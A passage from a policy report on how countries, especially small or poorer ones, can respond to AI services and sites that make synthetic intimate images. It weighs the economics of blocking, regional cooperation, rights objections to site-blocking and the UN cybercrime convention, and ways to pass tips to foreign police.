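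### Would a smaller country have the same power?

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines together have more than 400 million people, and Indonesia is one of X's largest markets. A company has much less reason to negotiate with smaller markets such as Sri Lanka or Zambia.

How an operator responds depends on what the market is worth to it. The Australian service that received the May direction had about 50,000 visits a month from Australia. Suppose 2% of those visits led to a $10 purchase, bringing in $10,000 a month, and age checks would cost $15,000. Leaving would then be cheaper than complying, and much cheaper than risking a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. In a poor country the same number of visits might bring in $1,000, so the operator would leave even more readily if it took the threat of a penalty seriously, and would carry on if it did not.

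A small country can therefore sometimes get an operator to leave but will rarely get it to improve its product. The operator's departure helps the student, though her classmate can still use other tools or reach the old one through a virtual private network. A long block on a general service such as Grok would also deprive the country of a chatbot that people use for work and homework.

Countries could negotiate with operators together. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok within a week of each other but accepted separate assurances at different times. They could have agreed on one test, in Malay, Indonesian and Filipino, and restored access only when Grok passed it. A shared test would let smaller neighbours without technical staff take part. No regional body appears to have tried this with an AI service.

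### Objections to blocking and to the UN convention

Rights groups object that governments rarely use a power to block abusive sites only for that purpose. In Indonesia, for example, the ministry used the same regulation in 2022 to block PayPal and the games store Steam because they had not registered with the government, and PayPal users lost access to their money. Governments that shut down the internet during protests could also use a new site-blocking system to do so.

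Supporters of blocking reply that international human rights law permits restrictions on speech that have a clear legal basis, serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary. Blocking a site that only undresses women in images removes hardly any lawful speech. Blocking all of Grok is harder to justify, since most of its uses were harmless. Requiring a judge's approval, published reasons and an expiry date would answer much of the objection. However, those safeguards need independent courts, which some countries with weak enforcement lack.

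The objections to the UN convention are more serious because countries can use it to obtain private data from abroad. Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argue that the four-year threshold covers anything a government chooses to punish heavily. Nigerian law, for instance, punishes some public displays of a same-sex relationship with ten years in prison. A country with such a law could use the treaty, which governments also promote as protection for women, to request a gay man's messages from another country.

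Defenders of the convention point to its human rights article and its grounds for refusing a request. A state may decline to help if the act is not a crime under its own law, or if it has substantial grounds to believe the request aims to punish someone for their sex, religion, ethnic origin or political opinions. Sexual orientation is not on the list. These protections work when the state receiving the request cares about rights, but they do little when two governments with the same repressive law cooperate.

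A country can lower the risk by creating a specific offence for synthetic intimate images and limiting its own requests to offences of that kind, though it cannot control what other members request.

### What a weaker state can borrow

The Italian police contributed to the June case mainly by telling the Americans about the site. A unit in Sri Lanka or Nigeria could do the same without a forensic laboratory or a complete request for mutual legal assistance. It needs the web address, saved copies of the pages, the names of a few victims willing to speak, and some sign of a link to the country receiving the tip, such as an American server or a .com address. A helpline that already documents cases could assemble most of this with the victims' permission.

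The drawback is that the receiving authority sets the priorities. A site with 14,000 victims, including heads of state, gets attention that a group chat of 30 students will not. Tips about private individuals would have a better chance of being pursued if several countries combined their complaints about one operator into a case with hundreds of victims before sending it to Washington or Paris.

Tips could also go to the country where the operator lives or registered a company, even if the site is elsewhere. Several of San Francisco's defendants had links to Britain or Estonia, whose police have skills and treaties that the student's police lack. Mutual legal assistance is still worth the wait when local police have a suspect and need records to prove the case, but it is a poor way to get a picture offline, because the picture can spread in far less than ten months.
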